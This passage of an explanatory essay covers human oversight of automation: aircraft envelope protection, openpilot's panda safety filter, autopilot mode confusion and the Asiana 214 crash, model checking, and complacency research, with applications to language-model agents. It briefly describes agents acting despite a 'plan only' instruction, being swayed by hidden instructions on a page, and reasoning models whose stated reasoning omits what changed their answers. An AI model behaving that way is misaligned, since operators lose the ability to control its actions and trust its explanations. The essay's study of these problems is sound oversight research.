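Aircraft makers have disagreed for decades about whether a filter should be able to override the pilot. On Airbus airliners since the A320, which entered service in 1988, the pilot's sidestick commands pass through computers that keep the aircraft inside a *flight envelope*, a set of limits on attitude, speed and load. In normal operation, the pilot can't bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees or, with the flaps retracted, pull more than 2.5 g (two and a half times the force of gravity), and holding the stick fully back does not stall the wing.

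The Boeing 777 also has computers between the pilot and the control surfaces, but they make it harder, rather than impossible, to exceed a limit. Beyond a bank of about 35 degrees, for instance, the control wheel pushes back, but a pilot who pushes harder can bank further.

Supporters of the Airbus approach argue that people under extreme stress make errors that a computer can prevent, and that a hard limit makes the aircraft's full performance easier to use. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get close to the wing's maximum lift without having to feel for the edge of a stall. The protection helped in 2009, when an A320 lost both engines and its captain landed it on the Hudson River. He flew the final approach slowly, and the computers guarded against a stall, but they also weakened the aircraft's response when he pulled the nose up just before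 touchdown.

Boeing argues that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and that a pilot may have to damage the aircraft to save it. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747SP rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific. The crew recovered by pulling around 5 g, which bent the wings and tore off parts of the tail, and landed in San Francisco. A hard limit of 2.5 g might have made that recovery impossible. The usual reply is that an aircraft with envelope protection would probably not have rolled over.

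Which side is right depends on whether a pilot is more likely to exceed a correct limit by mistake or to face a limit that is wrong for the situation. Bad sensor data can cause the second problem even on an ordinary flight. In 2008, computers on a Qantas Airbus A330 acted on false readings of the wing's angle to the airflow and pitched the nose down in cruise, injuring more than a hundred people. Boeing's approach doesn't prevent every such fault either, since a system can push the nose down through a different control surface, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. Accident totals don't settle the question, because the two makers' fleets also differ in age, routes and crew training.

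The case for a hard limit in an AI layer depends on how well people know where the limit belongs. Engineers can use test flights to measure when a wing stalls. The racing filter's limits came from a neural network's estimate, so the operator has more reason to want a way to override them.

### openpilot

openpilot, open-source software from the company comma.ai, uses all these rules in some form. It adds lane centring and adaptive cruise control to ordinary cars. A device with cameras works out where the car should go and sends it steering and speed commands. The driver keeps the wheel and pedals.

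*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post on comma.ai's blog from the time of an earlier device called the EON, sets out three principles:

- The driver must always pay attention.
- The driver must always be able to retake manual control immediately.
- The car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely.

A driver-facing camera, a detector for hands on the wheel, or both support the principle of attention. A separate microcontroller, the panda, enforces immediate takeover. It sits between the device and the car, so every command from openpilot passes through it. Turning on cruise control sets the panda's "controls_allowed" variable to true, and cancelling it sets the variable to false. While the variable is false, the panda blocks openpilot's control commands.

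Pressing the brake must always set the variable to false immediately. Suppose that openpilot is steering left towards a barrier and the driver brakes. The panda stops passing on the steering commands, even if the device keeps sending them. This works whether or not the software detects its error, and the software cannot resume until the driver engages it again. This is switching, and the switch is outside the part that may have failed. In the standard version described in the post, pressing the accelerator also cancels openpilot, though a setting lets the driver accelerate without cancelling it. The *Safety* page of comma.ai's current documentation lists only the brake pedal and the cancel button in its requirement for immediate takeover.

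A driver should be able to overpower openpilot's steering without using the brake, but only because the steering motor's torque is limited. An electric power steering motor can be stronger than a person. openpilot uses the carmaker's driver-assistance commands, which the car restricts, and the panda adds further limits. Under comma.ai's early rules for adapting openpilot to new cars, a driver was supposed to need less than 3 newton metres of extra torque to correct its steering. A modification that signals to the power steering that the car is parking could remove this protection, because the motor applies much more torque for parking than would be safe on a motorway.

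The panda is a filter like the Airbus computers, but it restricts the layer's commands rather than the human operator's. The driver can still steer or brake as sharply as the car allows. If the panda's limits are too tight, openpilot drives badly and the driver has to help, but the limits don't stop her from doing so. For example, *Limitations*, another page of the documentation, notes that openpilot may fail to follow a sharp curve because its steering torque is restricted.

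### How much time a limit gives the driver

The driver's override also has to come in time. Suppose a fault gives the car a constant extra sideways acceleration a. After a time t, it has moved sideways by

y = ½ · a · t²

If a fault adds 0.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration, the car moves ½ · 0.5 · 1² = 0.25 metres sideways during a reaction time of one second. At 3 m/s² it moves 1.5 metres. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it stays in its lane under the weaker fault but ends up 0.65 metres into the next lane under the stronger one.

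| Extra sideways acceleration | Shift after 1 second | Shift after 2 seconds | Time until the car reaches the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s² | 0.25 m | 1 m | 1.8 s |
| 2.5 m/s² | 1.25 m | 5 m | 0.8 s |
| 3 m/s² | 1.5 m | 6 m | 0.75 s |

A driver who takes twice as long to react finds the car four times as far off course, because the distance grows with the square of the time. The car also keeps drifting after she takes over. After one second at 3 m/s², it is moving sideways at 3 m/s, and correcting at 3 m/s² takes another second, during which it drifts another 1.5 metres. After one second at 0.5 m/s², it drifts only about 4 centimetres more while she corrects at 3 m/s².

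comma.ai's *Safety* page states that openpilot's sideways limits allow a deviation of one metre after 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation. If the acceleration were constant, it would be 2 · 1 / 0.9², or about 2.5 m/s², which is the middle row of the table. Real steering builds up over a moment, so this is a rough figure. Still, it implies that a driver who needs a full second to respond to the worst permitted command will already be over the line. A driver with her hands on the wheel may do better because she can feel the wheel start to turn. With an oncoming lorry in the next lane, a few tenths of a second could decide the outcome.

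*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) simulated attacks on a driver assistance system in which only the driver could prevent an accident. When the attack corrupted the path the car was trying to follow, even the fastest simulated driver, who reacted in 1 second, prevented only 77.5% of the accidents, and one who reacted in 3.5 seconds prevented 40%. The decline between these points was uneven, and real drivers may perform differently.

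### Whether safety depends on the neural network

comma.ai's blog post claims that none of openpilot's *functional safety* depends on the neural network, or on anything else that runs on the EON. Functional safety means that a fault in the control electronics does not create an unacceptable danger. The post therefore tells developers that they may freely change the driving model, the display or the tuning, as long as they leave the panda's code and the driver monitoring alone.

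The claim is sound for immediate takeover and gradual changes of path if the panda works. Even if the network output random steering commands, pressing the brake would still cancel them and the limits would still apply. A new, untested driving model therefore cannot make the car swerve faster than the old one was allowed to.

The panda can block a harmful command but cannot issue one that openpilot fails to send. *Limitations* warns that openpilot may not steer around stopped vehicles, pedestrians or barriers. If the network fails to detect a stopped lorry and the car keeps going straight, every command is within the limits. The same is true if the steering fails in a bend. A car at 90 km/h on a curve with a radius of 500 metres needs a sideways acceleration of 1.25 m/s² to follow it. If the car goes straight, it is about 0.6 metres off its path after one second and 1.4 metres after one and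 a half. comma.ai says in its post that "doing nothing is always a safe option" in a system of this type, but that is true only because a driver is supposed to be ready to intervene.

So the claim relies on the principle of attention, which the panda cannot enforce. The camera-based monitoring is part of openpilot's own software, outside the panda, so the post has to make an exception for it when inviting people to change everything else. *Limitations* says that the monitoring cannot always detect a tired or inattentive driver. The quality of the network also matters, because it determines how often the driver has to step in and because a driver who rarely has to may watch less closely.

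comma.ai does not claim that the limits are enough. The post calls safety as a whole "a holistic thing", and the *Safety* page describes an alert driver as "necessary, but not sufficient". The page now lists only takeover and gradual changes of path as the system's two main safety requirements, and treats attention as something the driver has to bring. That is a more accurate division of the work, since those are the two things the panda can enforce. Because the software is open source, even these depend on people leaving the checks in place. comma.ai forbids modified versions from weakening the driver monitoring or the limits and bans offenders from its servers, but a ban does not put the limits back into a car that is already running without them.

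## Knowing what the layer is doing and what it will do next

An operator who can override a layer still has to know when to do so. Earl Wiener, who studied airline cockpits in the 1980s, wrote that pilots commonly asked three questions about their automation: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next? A display can show what the automation is doing, but to explain that or predict the next action, a pilot must also know the rules for how the automation changes state.

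A *mode* is a state that determines how a system responds to a given input or situation. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a set of studies for NASA, Sarter and Woods (1993) describe an airliner in which pilots used a single display to enter either a vertical speed or an angle of descent. On that display, 2,500 feet a minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees. At 140 knots, a descent of 2.5 degrees is about 620 feet a minute, so a pilot who tries to enter that angle while in vertical speed mode may descend four times as fast as intended.

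That is a mode error. It usually follows from *mode confusion*, a mistaken belief about which mode is active. The pilot then experiences an *automation surprise*, in which automation does something its operator did not expect.

Older machines changed mode only when an operator commanded it. Newer ones also change mode on reaching a target or to protect the aircraft, and the same pilot action can have different effects at different times. Sarter and Woods cite the 1990 crash of an Airbus at Bangalore. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously set altitude when the pilot selected a lower one, the selection also activated a descent mode that left the engines idling. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact.

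### What pilots knew about their own automation

A flight management system flies an airliner along a route the pilots type in, or holds a speed, heading or altitude they set on a panel. Abbreviations on the main display show which modes are active. In Wiener's survey of Boeing 757 pilots, about 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them. About 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand.

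Sarter and Woods put the same statements to Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and asked them to describe actual incidents. They sent the survey to 887 pilots and got 135 replies. Twenty-eight reports involved mode changes that the pilots had not commanded, and another 38 involved the way the system calculates a descent. In 54 reports the system had rejected the pilot's data, most often because the airline was using three software versions that did not all accept the same format.

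One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000. They did not change the cruising altitude in the system. When they reached the point where descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots while they worked out why. They then started the descent themselves, and the system put the aircraft into a 6,000-feet-a-minute descent to get back to its planned path, which took it to its maximum speed.

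The replies are good evidence of the kinds of surprise that occur, but not of how often they occur, because pilots who had been surprised were probably more likely to answer.

Sarter also watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300 over 15 training sessions. The crews soon mastered the standard tasks, often as fixed sequences of steps. But even late in the training, a pilot who could describe what the autothrottle (the system that sets engine power) does in a normal takeoff might be unable to apply that knowledge to an aborted takeoff.

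The simulator experiment that followed deliberately tested such situations. Twenty airline pilots each flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience with the aircraft in service, and six were about to finish their training. An instructor played the other pilot and the air traffic controller. During quiet parts of the flight, the pilots answered questions about what the system would do.

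Just before takeoff, each pilot had to say how he would abort at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle moves the thrust levers forward again after a pilot pulls them back, so he has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting it, though three of them corrected themselves when asked about it directly. The other four gave the right answer at once, but one of them thought disconnecting was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen if he left the autothrottle on.

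Only five pilots expected both of the main mode indications that appear during the takeoff run, and three could predict neither. A pilot might have to leave the automatic approach mode quickly to avoid another aircraft, but seven did not know any way to do so, and at least seven named a method that would not have worked.

Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. Experienced pilots did better than trainees on some of the other tasks. For example, five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate a mode after entering new values for it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots.

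Sarter and Woods chose situations they already knew to be difficult, so the error rates don't estimate how often pilots go wrong in service. Some of the answers were also only verbal. Two pilots said they would hold the thrust levers back by hand in an aborted takeoff, but Sarter and Woods doubted this, since a pilot who doesn't expect the levers to move has no reason to hold them. Pilots also seemed unaware of the gaps in their knowledge, which is more troubling for supervision. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." He could fly for years using the modes he understood without discovering that he didn't understand the others.

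Surprises were still common two decades later. In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) reviewed 558 reports that airline crews filed with a US safety reporting system in 2012, and found 234 in which the automation had surprised the pilots. In 64% of these, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. When the aircraft strayed sideways off course, the air traffic controller noticed before the pilots in 63% of cases. Pilots' own actions set off two thirds of the surprises with a known cause, and about half of those pilots had been trying to follow a controller's instruction. These reports are also voluntary, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate per flight.

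### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 of Asiana Airlines struck a seawall in front of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The accident report, the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), comes from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents. It describes a captain who was new to the 777, with an instructor beside him, approaching too high in clear weather. The modes then changed as follows:

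1. To descend faster, the captain selected a mode called flight level change. The altitude set on the panel was higher than the aircraft, so the system began to climb.
2. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed.
3. He lowered the nose to descend. Neither he, the instructor nor a third pilot in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD.

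At 500 feet the speed had just fallen to the intended 137 knots, but the engines were still idling and the speed kept falling. The crew noticed the problem at about 200 feet. They didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft was no longer able to.

The captain had thought that the autothrottle was "always working", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing*. He had some reason to think so, because the 777's autothrottle can "wake up" and add power if the speed drops too low. But AOPA, a US pilots' association, explains that Boeing had not designed it to do so in HOLD while at least one of the flight directors, which show each pilot how to steer, was on. Informa Markets reports that the NTSB found such a function would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact if it had been available.

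The crew nearly restored speed control by accident. Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of switching off both flight directors on a visual approach and then turning one back on. If both had been off at once, the autothrottle would have held 137 knots, but the crew moved both switches without ever having the two off together.

Few pilots could have predicted this behaviour. A test pilot from the US aviation authority who had flown the Boeing 787, which has a similar autothrottle, told investigators that he did not understand the feature either, according to FlightGlobal. The head of training at a large 777 operator did not think the feature was widely known.

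Mode confusion explains why the captain left the speed to the autothrottle, but it only partly explains the crash. The NTSB's probable cause also includes poor management of the descent, inadequate monitoring of the airspeed and a late decision to abandon the landing. The contributing factors it lists include fatigue and the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described inadequately. Checking the airspeed would have revealed the danger even to someone who knew nothing about HOLD, but the crew had less reason to check it because they believed the automation was controlling the speed.

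### Searching for surprises before they happen

A designer can look for some of these traps before an incident occurs. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) wrote one description of how the automation behaves and another of how its operator thinks it behaves, which is her *mental model*. A program then tried every possible sequence of events to check whether the two descriptions ever differed, a method called *model checking*.

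His example came from a NASA simulator study of the MD-88 airliner. A crew at 2,100 feet received permission to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet on the panel, which armed "altitude capture", the function that makes the aircraft level off. Just above 4,000 feet, the autopilot began to level off. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. The aircraft flew through 5,000 feet, and he said, "Oops, it didn't arm." It had armed, but his adjustment had cancelled the levelling off. The aircraft reached about 5,500 feet.

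Rushby needed only two variables for the autopilot. The *pitch mode* M determines how the aircraft climbs or levels off, and can be vertical speed, airspeed, capture or hold. The other variable, A, is true if capture is armed. In his first version, the following rules changed them:

- The pilot can set M to vertical speed, airspeed or hold at any time.
- The capture button switches A between true and false.
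- When the aircraft nears the selected altitude and A is true, M becomes capture and A becomes false.
- When it arrives at that altitude in capture mode, or with A still true, M becomes hold and A is false.

The pilot's mental model is simpler. It has one variable, E, which is true if she expects the aircraft to level off at the selected altitude. The capture button also switches E, arriving at the altitude makes it false, and nothing else affects it. She may know that a capture mode exists, but she regards it as a detail of how the aircraft levels off.

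The aircraft will level off if capture is armed or already under way. The two descriptions therefore agree as long as

E = (A or M = capture)

The program starts with capture off and applies every rule, then applies every rule again to each new combination of values. M has four values and A and E have two each, so there are at most 4 · 2 · 2 = 16 combinations and the search must end. It took 0.24 seconds to find this sequence:

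| Event | Pitch mode (M) | Capture armed (A) | Aircraft will level off | Pilot expects it to (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

The last row shows what happened to the captain. The conditions for it are already present in the row above, although the aircraft is still doing what the pilot expects. The only sign of this in the cockpit was a small window changing from "ALT" to blank.

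Two other researchers, Leveson and Palmer, had found the same flaw by examining a description of the autopilot by hand, and had proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft holds its new altitude. Rushby added this repair to his model and searched again. The program found that a pilot who pressed "hold" on the way up would now disarm capture without expecting to. He changed that too, and the next search found that if the pilot pressed the capture button again during the levelling manoeuvre, she would think she had cancelled it, but the aircraft would level off anyway.

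He fixed this by making the button do nothing in capture mode, and the search then found no more disagreements. But he had made the same change to the mental model, so the result holds only for a pilot who knows that the button does nothing in that mode.

Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot, whose expectation, E, could flip at any moment. When he added a light that was on exactly when capture was armed, and had the pilot check it before each action, her expectation was correct after every action. A good display can therefore substitute for memory if the operator looks at it. The method does not predict whether she will, and Rushby states that it leaves out problems of attention and recall.

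The search also depends on its descriptions of the autopilot and the pilot's mental model. Rushby did not know whether his rules matched the real autopilot, and he chose a plausible mental model rather than measuring a pilot's. That is acceptable for finding traps, since a designer can examine each one, but finding none doesn't prove that pilots will not be surprised. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, later combined the search with simulation to get the advantages of both.

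### Permission settings are modes

Agents based on language models often let the user choose how much they may do without asking. Typically, the user can set the agent to ask before each action, act without asking, or only plan. These settings are modes in the same sense as an autopilot's. If the user types "delete the old drafts", the agent may request permission, delete them, or describe how it would delete them, depending on the setting.

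Rushby's method fits such settings well. For example, an agent might be set to ask each time. The user switches it to "plan only", reads its plan for a booking and approves it, expecting the agent to go back to asking. Instead, the software switches to automatic approval so that the agent can carry out the plan, and stays there. After only two actions, her mental model no longer matches the actual setting. She may find out an hour later, when she requests something else and the agent does it straight away. A search would find this sequence at once, and the designer could fix it by restoring the earlier setting when the plan is complete.

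A "don't ask again" box should get the same check, because the user may think it applies to one website when the software applies it to all of them. Modes that depend on something other than a setting, such as the type of login in Lightfall, should get it too.

The check is only as reliable as the software's enforcement of the rules in the state machine. If the software removes the agent's ability to click and write files in "plan only" mode, that rule belongs in the state machine. If "plan only" is just an instruction to the language model, the model may act anyway, and the state machine describes only the behavior the designer intended.

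The agent's choice of action is harder to predict. Rushby could ignore the aircraft's exact altitude because the autopilot's written rules depended only on whether the aircraft was near its target. A language model has no such list of rules. Its next action depends on all the text and images it is given, including the request, the page and its own earlier steps. A differently worded banner on a rental site might lead it to choose another house, and nobody can say in advance which differences matter. A designer can therefore establish that an agent in "plan only" mode cannot pay, but not which house it will choose once it is allowed to pay.

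This makes predicting what comes next harder than it was for pilots. A pilot who had learnt all the rules could, in principle, predict the next mode, but an agent's operator has to rely on her experience of similar tasks and on what the agent displays.

### Showing state and intention

Operators may not notice information just because it is on the screen. In Sarter and Woods's experiment, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway failed during the final descent, and the matching symbols disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at that display; the delay was not timed exactly. Sarter and Woods concluded that an absence is a poor way to signal a fault. The blank window on the MD-88 had the same weakness.

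Labels can also be too similar. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) reported that many mode labels on the MD-11 airliner looked alike but could lead to very different flight paths. The pilots' training material covered fewer than half of the rules, so a pilot who read the label correctly might still not know what it meant.

In many of the incident reports Trippe and Mauro studied, the automation had done exactly what the pilots had programmed, and the error became visible only when the aircraft was well off its path. They therefore recommended displays that show where the automation is about to take the aircraft. A map line turning the wrong way would have shown the error earlier. This is a sensible inference from the incidents, but they did not test such a display.

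*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) provides some experimental support from the control of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, participants chose between two plans recommended by a software agent, whose first choice was wrong in three missions out of eight. Participants chose better when the display also showed the agent's reasoning, and better still when it added projected outcomes and their uncertainty. Their workload and response times did not increase. The experiment measured decisions rather than understanding, and participants could take their time over a recommendation, which is easier than following an agent that is already clicking. The agent's frequent errors also gave them good reason to read its explanations.

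For a language-model agent, the simplest useful display would always show the current permission setting next to the box where the user types. It would serve the same purpose as Rushby's light, because the user would see it just before giving each instruction.

Displays of intention vary more in how reliably they predict what the layer will do. An operator can read the script that the Accelerator Assistant submits for approval and know what will happen, because the computer will run that script. If a computer-use agent announces "next I will set the dates to May" and then decides again from a new screenshot, the announcement is only a forecast, and a pop-up may change what the agent does. If there is a pause between the forecast and the next action, the operator can compare the two and stop the agent when they differ.

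### Stated reasons and actual causes

An agent may also explain its choice: "I chose this house because it allows refunds." The user can check on the site whether the house allows refunds, and she knows whether she asked for that, but she cannot see whether that is why the agent chose it. The agent may have picked the house because it was at the top of the page and still given refunds as the reason.

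To find the cause, someone has to change the suspected factor and run the agent again. If the agent still picks the same house when the request no longer mentions refunds, refunds probably didn't determine the choice. If it picks whichever house is at the top of the list, the position probably did. Each version needs several runs because a language model may answer differently each time.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether language models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer, and looked at the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models date from early 2025 and were answering exam questions rather than operating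 software, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. But the results show that a fluent, relevant explanation can leave out what changed the answer.

A stated reason can still help the operator, whether or not it caused the agent's action. If the agent writes that it is looking for houses in June because the user asked for June, an operator who asked for a different month can see the mistake and stop the agent before it pays. How often people catch such mistakes depends on how much they have to read. But a reason that looks sound does little to rule out other causes of the click, such as a sponsored listing or a hidden instruction on the page.

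## Watching a layer that is usually right

Even a good display of what the layer will do next helps only if the operator is watching it. Frequent failures give her a reason to watch, but after weeks without one, watching gets harder and seems less worthwhile.

### Why monitoring weakens

Psychologists call the ability to keep watching for rare and unpredictable signals *vigilance*. The decline Bainbridge described also occurs in cars. Drivers watching for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive with partial automation spotted fewer of them as the drive went on. They also reported high workload and stress, even though the car did the driving.

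Some of the lost attention goes to unrelated thoughts. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, report estimates that people's minds wander between 24% and 60% of the time, depending on the study. They describe an experiment by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew approaches in a simulator and answered questions about what they were thinking. When the pilots had nothing to do with the system, their minds wandered more at higher levels of automation. They tended to spend the time that automation freed thinking about other things instead of planning the rest of the flight.

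Gouraud and colleagues cite a laboratory task in which people detected a smaller share of signals when signals were rarer. An operator may therefore miss a larger share of a reliable layer's failures than of an unreliable one's, but the reliable layer can still let fewer failures through overall. Suppose one agent gets 10 bookings in 100 wrong and its user catches 80% of the errors, so 2 get through. A better agent gets 2 in 100 wrong, but its user has almost stopped looking and catches only 30%, so 1.4 get through.

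Checking also starts to look like a waste of time. If a check takes 30 seconds and catches every error, a user whose agent gets one booking in ten wrong spends an average of 5 minutes checking for each error she finds. If the agent gets one in 200 wrong, she spends 100 minutes. That may be worth it for a non-refundable holiday, but hardly for a cinema seat.

Her own experience is a poor guide to the failure rate. An agent that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 runs without a failure (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 100 good runs do not rule out a rate of nearly 3%. Only the runs she checked count towards the 100, because a failure such as a booking for the wrong month can look like a success until she arrives at the house.

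### The complacency experiment of 1993

*Complacency* means monitoring automation less than its risk of failure warrants, usually after it has worked reliably for a long time. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) published the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance.

Their participants, who were not pilots, used a simple flight simulation in which they kept a moving marker on target by hand, managed the fuel, and supervised an automatic system that monitored the engines. When the system missed a malfunction, the participants had to notice it and step in. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and rose and fell for others.

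After about 20 minutes, the participants whose system had constant reliability were detecting fewer of its failures than those whose system had variable reliability. According to Gouraud and colleagues, people detected over 70% of malfunctions when they monitored the engines by hand, but substantially fewer when the automation did the monitoring and they also had the other two tasks.

In another condition, participants only had to supervise the automatic system. They detected its failures very efficiently, regardless of whether its reliability was constant or variable. The automation had not changed, so the poor detection in the main condition probably came from competition with the other tasks. The marker drifted off target if a participant neglected it, whereas the automation usually managed the engines without help.

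This suggests that an operator's other work matters as much as her attitude. People usually give a job to a computer-use agent so that they can do something else, which puts them in the condition where detection was poor. But detection also declines in vigilance experiments, which usually give people a single task, so the finding does not show that someone with nothing else to do can watch indefinitely.

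### What later research kept and corrected

Later researchers kept the finding but came to describe complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to the manual ones (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*). Eye-tracking studies support this account, since operators who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed its work. Both experts and novices shift their attention this way. Less reliable automation makes people more watchful, but in one experiment that Merritt and colleagues cite, people still detected fewer errors under unreliable automation than when they did the task by hand.

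Two teams of researchers found that putting the automated task in the middle of the screen, where the operator can hardly avoid looking at it, did not eliminate complacency. An operator can look at a display while her attention is on something else.

The shift of attention can also be reasonable. Early studies inferred complacency from missed failures, but even a careful operator will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something goes wrong. Some researchers therefore compare how often an operator checks with how often she should, given the failure rate and her other duties. If a fault in a chemical process takes ten minutes to become dangerous and two minutes to correct, an operator who checks every five minutes is not complacent, although she may notice the fault several minutes late. Checking only every half hour would be complacent, even if nothing went wrong during her shift.

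This standard is harder to apply to a computer-use agent. An engineer can often measure how fast a tank fills, but an agent's mistake may take half a minute to have consequences in one task and a week in the next.

### Whether more automation makes failures harder to handle

If the layer does more of the work, the operator has less to do and may know less about the situation when the layer fails. More automation should improve performance while the automation works and worsen performance when it fails. Researchers call this expected pattern the *lumberjack effect*, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the main evidence for it, their own 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a 2020 reply to critics.

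Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of them reported how large their effects were, so the team worked with ranks. It ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by results, and gave two conditions different ranks for results only if the difference between them was statistically significant. It then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, using a measure called Kendall's tau. Without ties, this is

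τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and people recover worse from a failure at each higher degree. All three possible pairs are in the opposite order, so τ = (0 − 3)/3 = −1. If one pair is in the same order and two are in the opposite order, τ = (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33. The team averaged these values over the experiments that had measured the same thing:

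| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The first three averages differed significantly from zero, and the one for workload narrowly missed significance. The results fit the lumberjack effect. They are also evidence against the common advice to choose a medium degree of automation, because the team found no threshold below which automation brought benefits without drawbacks.

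The trade-off looked sharpest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the booking example, that is the step from marking the houses without refunds to recommending one house. Across the six experiments that covered this step, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The team attributes this to people staying better informed when they choose the action themselves. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and members of that team ran both, so the −0.90 justifies further testing but is not an established figure.

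The method has other limits. Ranks show the direction of an effect but not its size, so a recovery that takes a second longer can count as much as one that takes a minute longer. The measure of performance after a breakdown also includes cases in which the automation stopped working and people had to do the task by hand. A booking agent more often keeps working but gets something wrong. The meta-analysis counted failure to notice wrong advice as a loss of situation awareness, so its −0.29 is the more relevant result for such an agent.

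### Professionals in a simulated control room

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), objected that these experiments provide little evidence about complex workplaces. The participants in 14 of the 18 were students, who typically learn a laboratory task in a few hours.

Jamieson and Skraaning looked at the remaining four experiments separately. In one, military personnel did routine work worse with more automation. In two others, one of them with air traffic controllers, the degree of automation had no effect on anything the 2014 meta-analysis recorded. In the fourth, airline pilots did better with more automation while it worked. Jamieson and Skraaning saw little support in these results for predictions about professionals. But only the experiment with controllers measured performance after the automation failed, so the other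 three could hardly show that recovery gets worse. The meta-analysis also cites the experiment with pilots as an example of the trade-off, although its table lists only the pilots' routine performance.

Jamieson and Skraaning studied licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. The crews used a computerised system that helped them run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, with four degrees of automation, from manual work upwards. When a valve did not close in the failure scenario, crews with more automation handled it no worse and scored higher on situation awareness. In their full 2019 report, the researchers concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

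Wickens and colleagues' most serious objection is that the valve failed while the automation kept working. A procedure system that is working properly may well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and the lumberjack effect does not predict otherwise. Similarly, taking a rental site offline might show that a user copes very well with the outage, but not whether she notices when her booking agent picks the wrong month.

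The situation awareness score is also open to question because it measured whether operators knew which readings were important at a given moment. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues would have preferred a measure of whether operators knew the current values.

Jamieson and Skraaning add that the study had only eight crews in each condition, which may be too few to detect a difference, and that it did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off in either direction. In their self-ratings, the operators did report more problems from being out of the loop at higher degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not suffered.

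Because of these objections, the control-room study can't count as evidence against the lumberjack effect, though it is still evidence that a working aid did not make professionals worse at handling a fault in the plant. But the objections don't fill the gap that Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out. Years of training might protect professionals from losing track of the process, and the 2014 data can't show whether they do. Wickens and colleagues themselves call it an open question whether the effect applies in real workplaces.

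The meta-analysis may therefore apply better to people using an agent at home than to control-room crews. Someone using an agent to book a holiday house is more like a student in a laboratory than a licensed nuclear operator, although she already knows how to make the booking by hand.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that a single scale of automation is useful in practice. They quote an official US report which found that several airlines had written fixed levels of automation into their policies and later dropped them. Pilots combine the autopilot, the autothrottle and other functions in different ways, and these combinations don't fall in order from least to most automated. AI agents are hard to rank for the same reason. If one user lets an agent edit files freely but requires approval for every payment, and her colleague does the reverse, neither agent is clearly more automated.

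### Attention in partly automated cars

Studies of driving provide a large body of evidence on how people supervise automation outside a control room. With partial automation such as openpilot, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared partially automated driving with manual driving. Nineteen took place on real roads and 22 in simulators.

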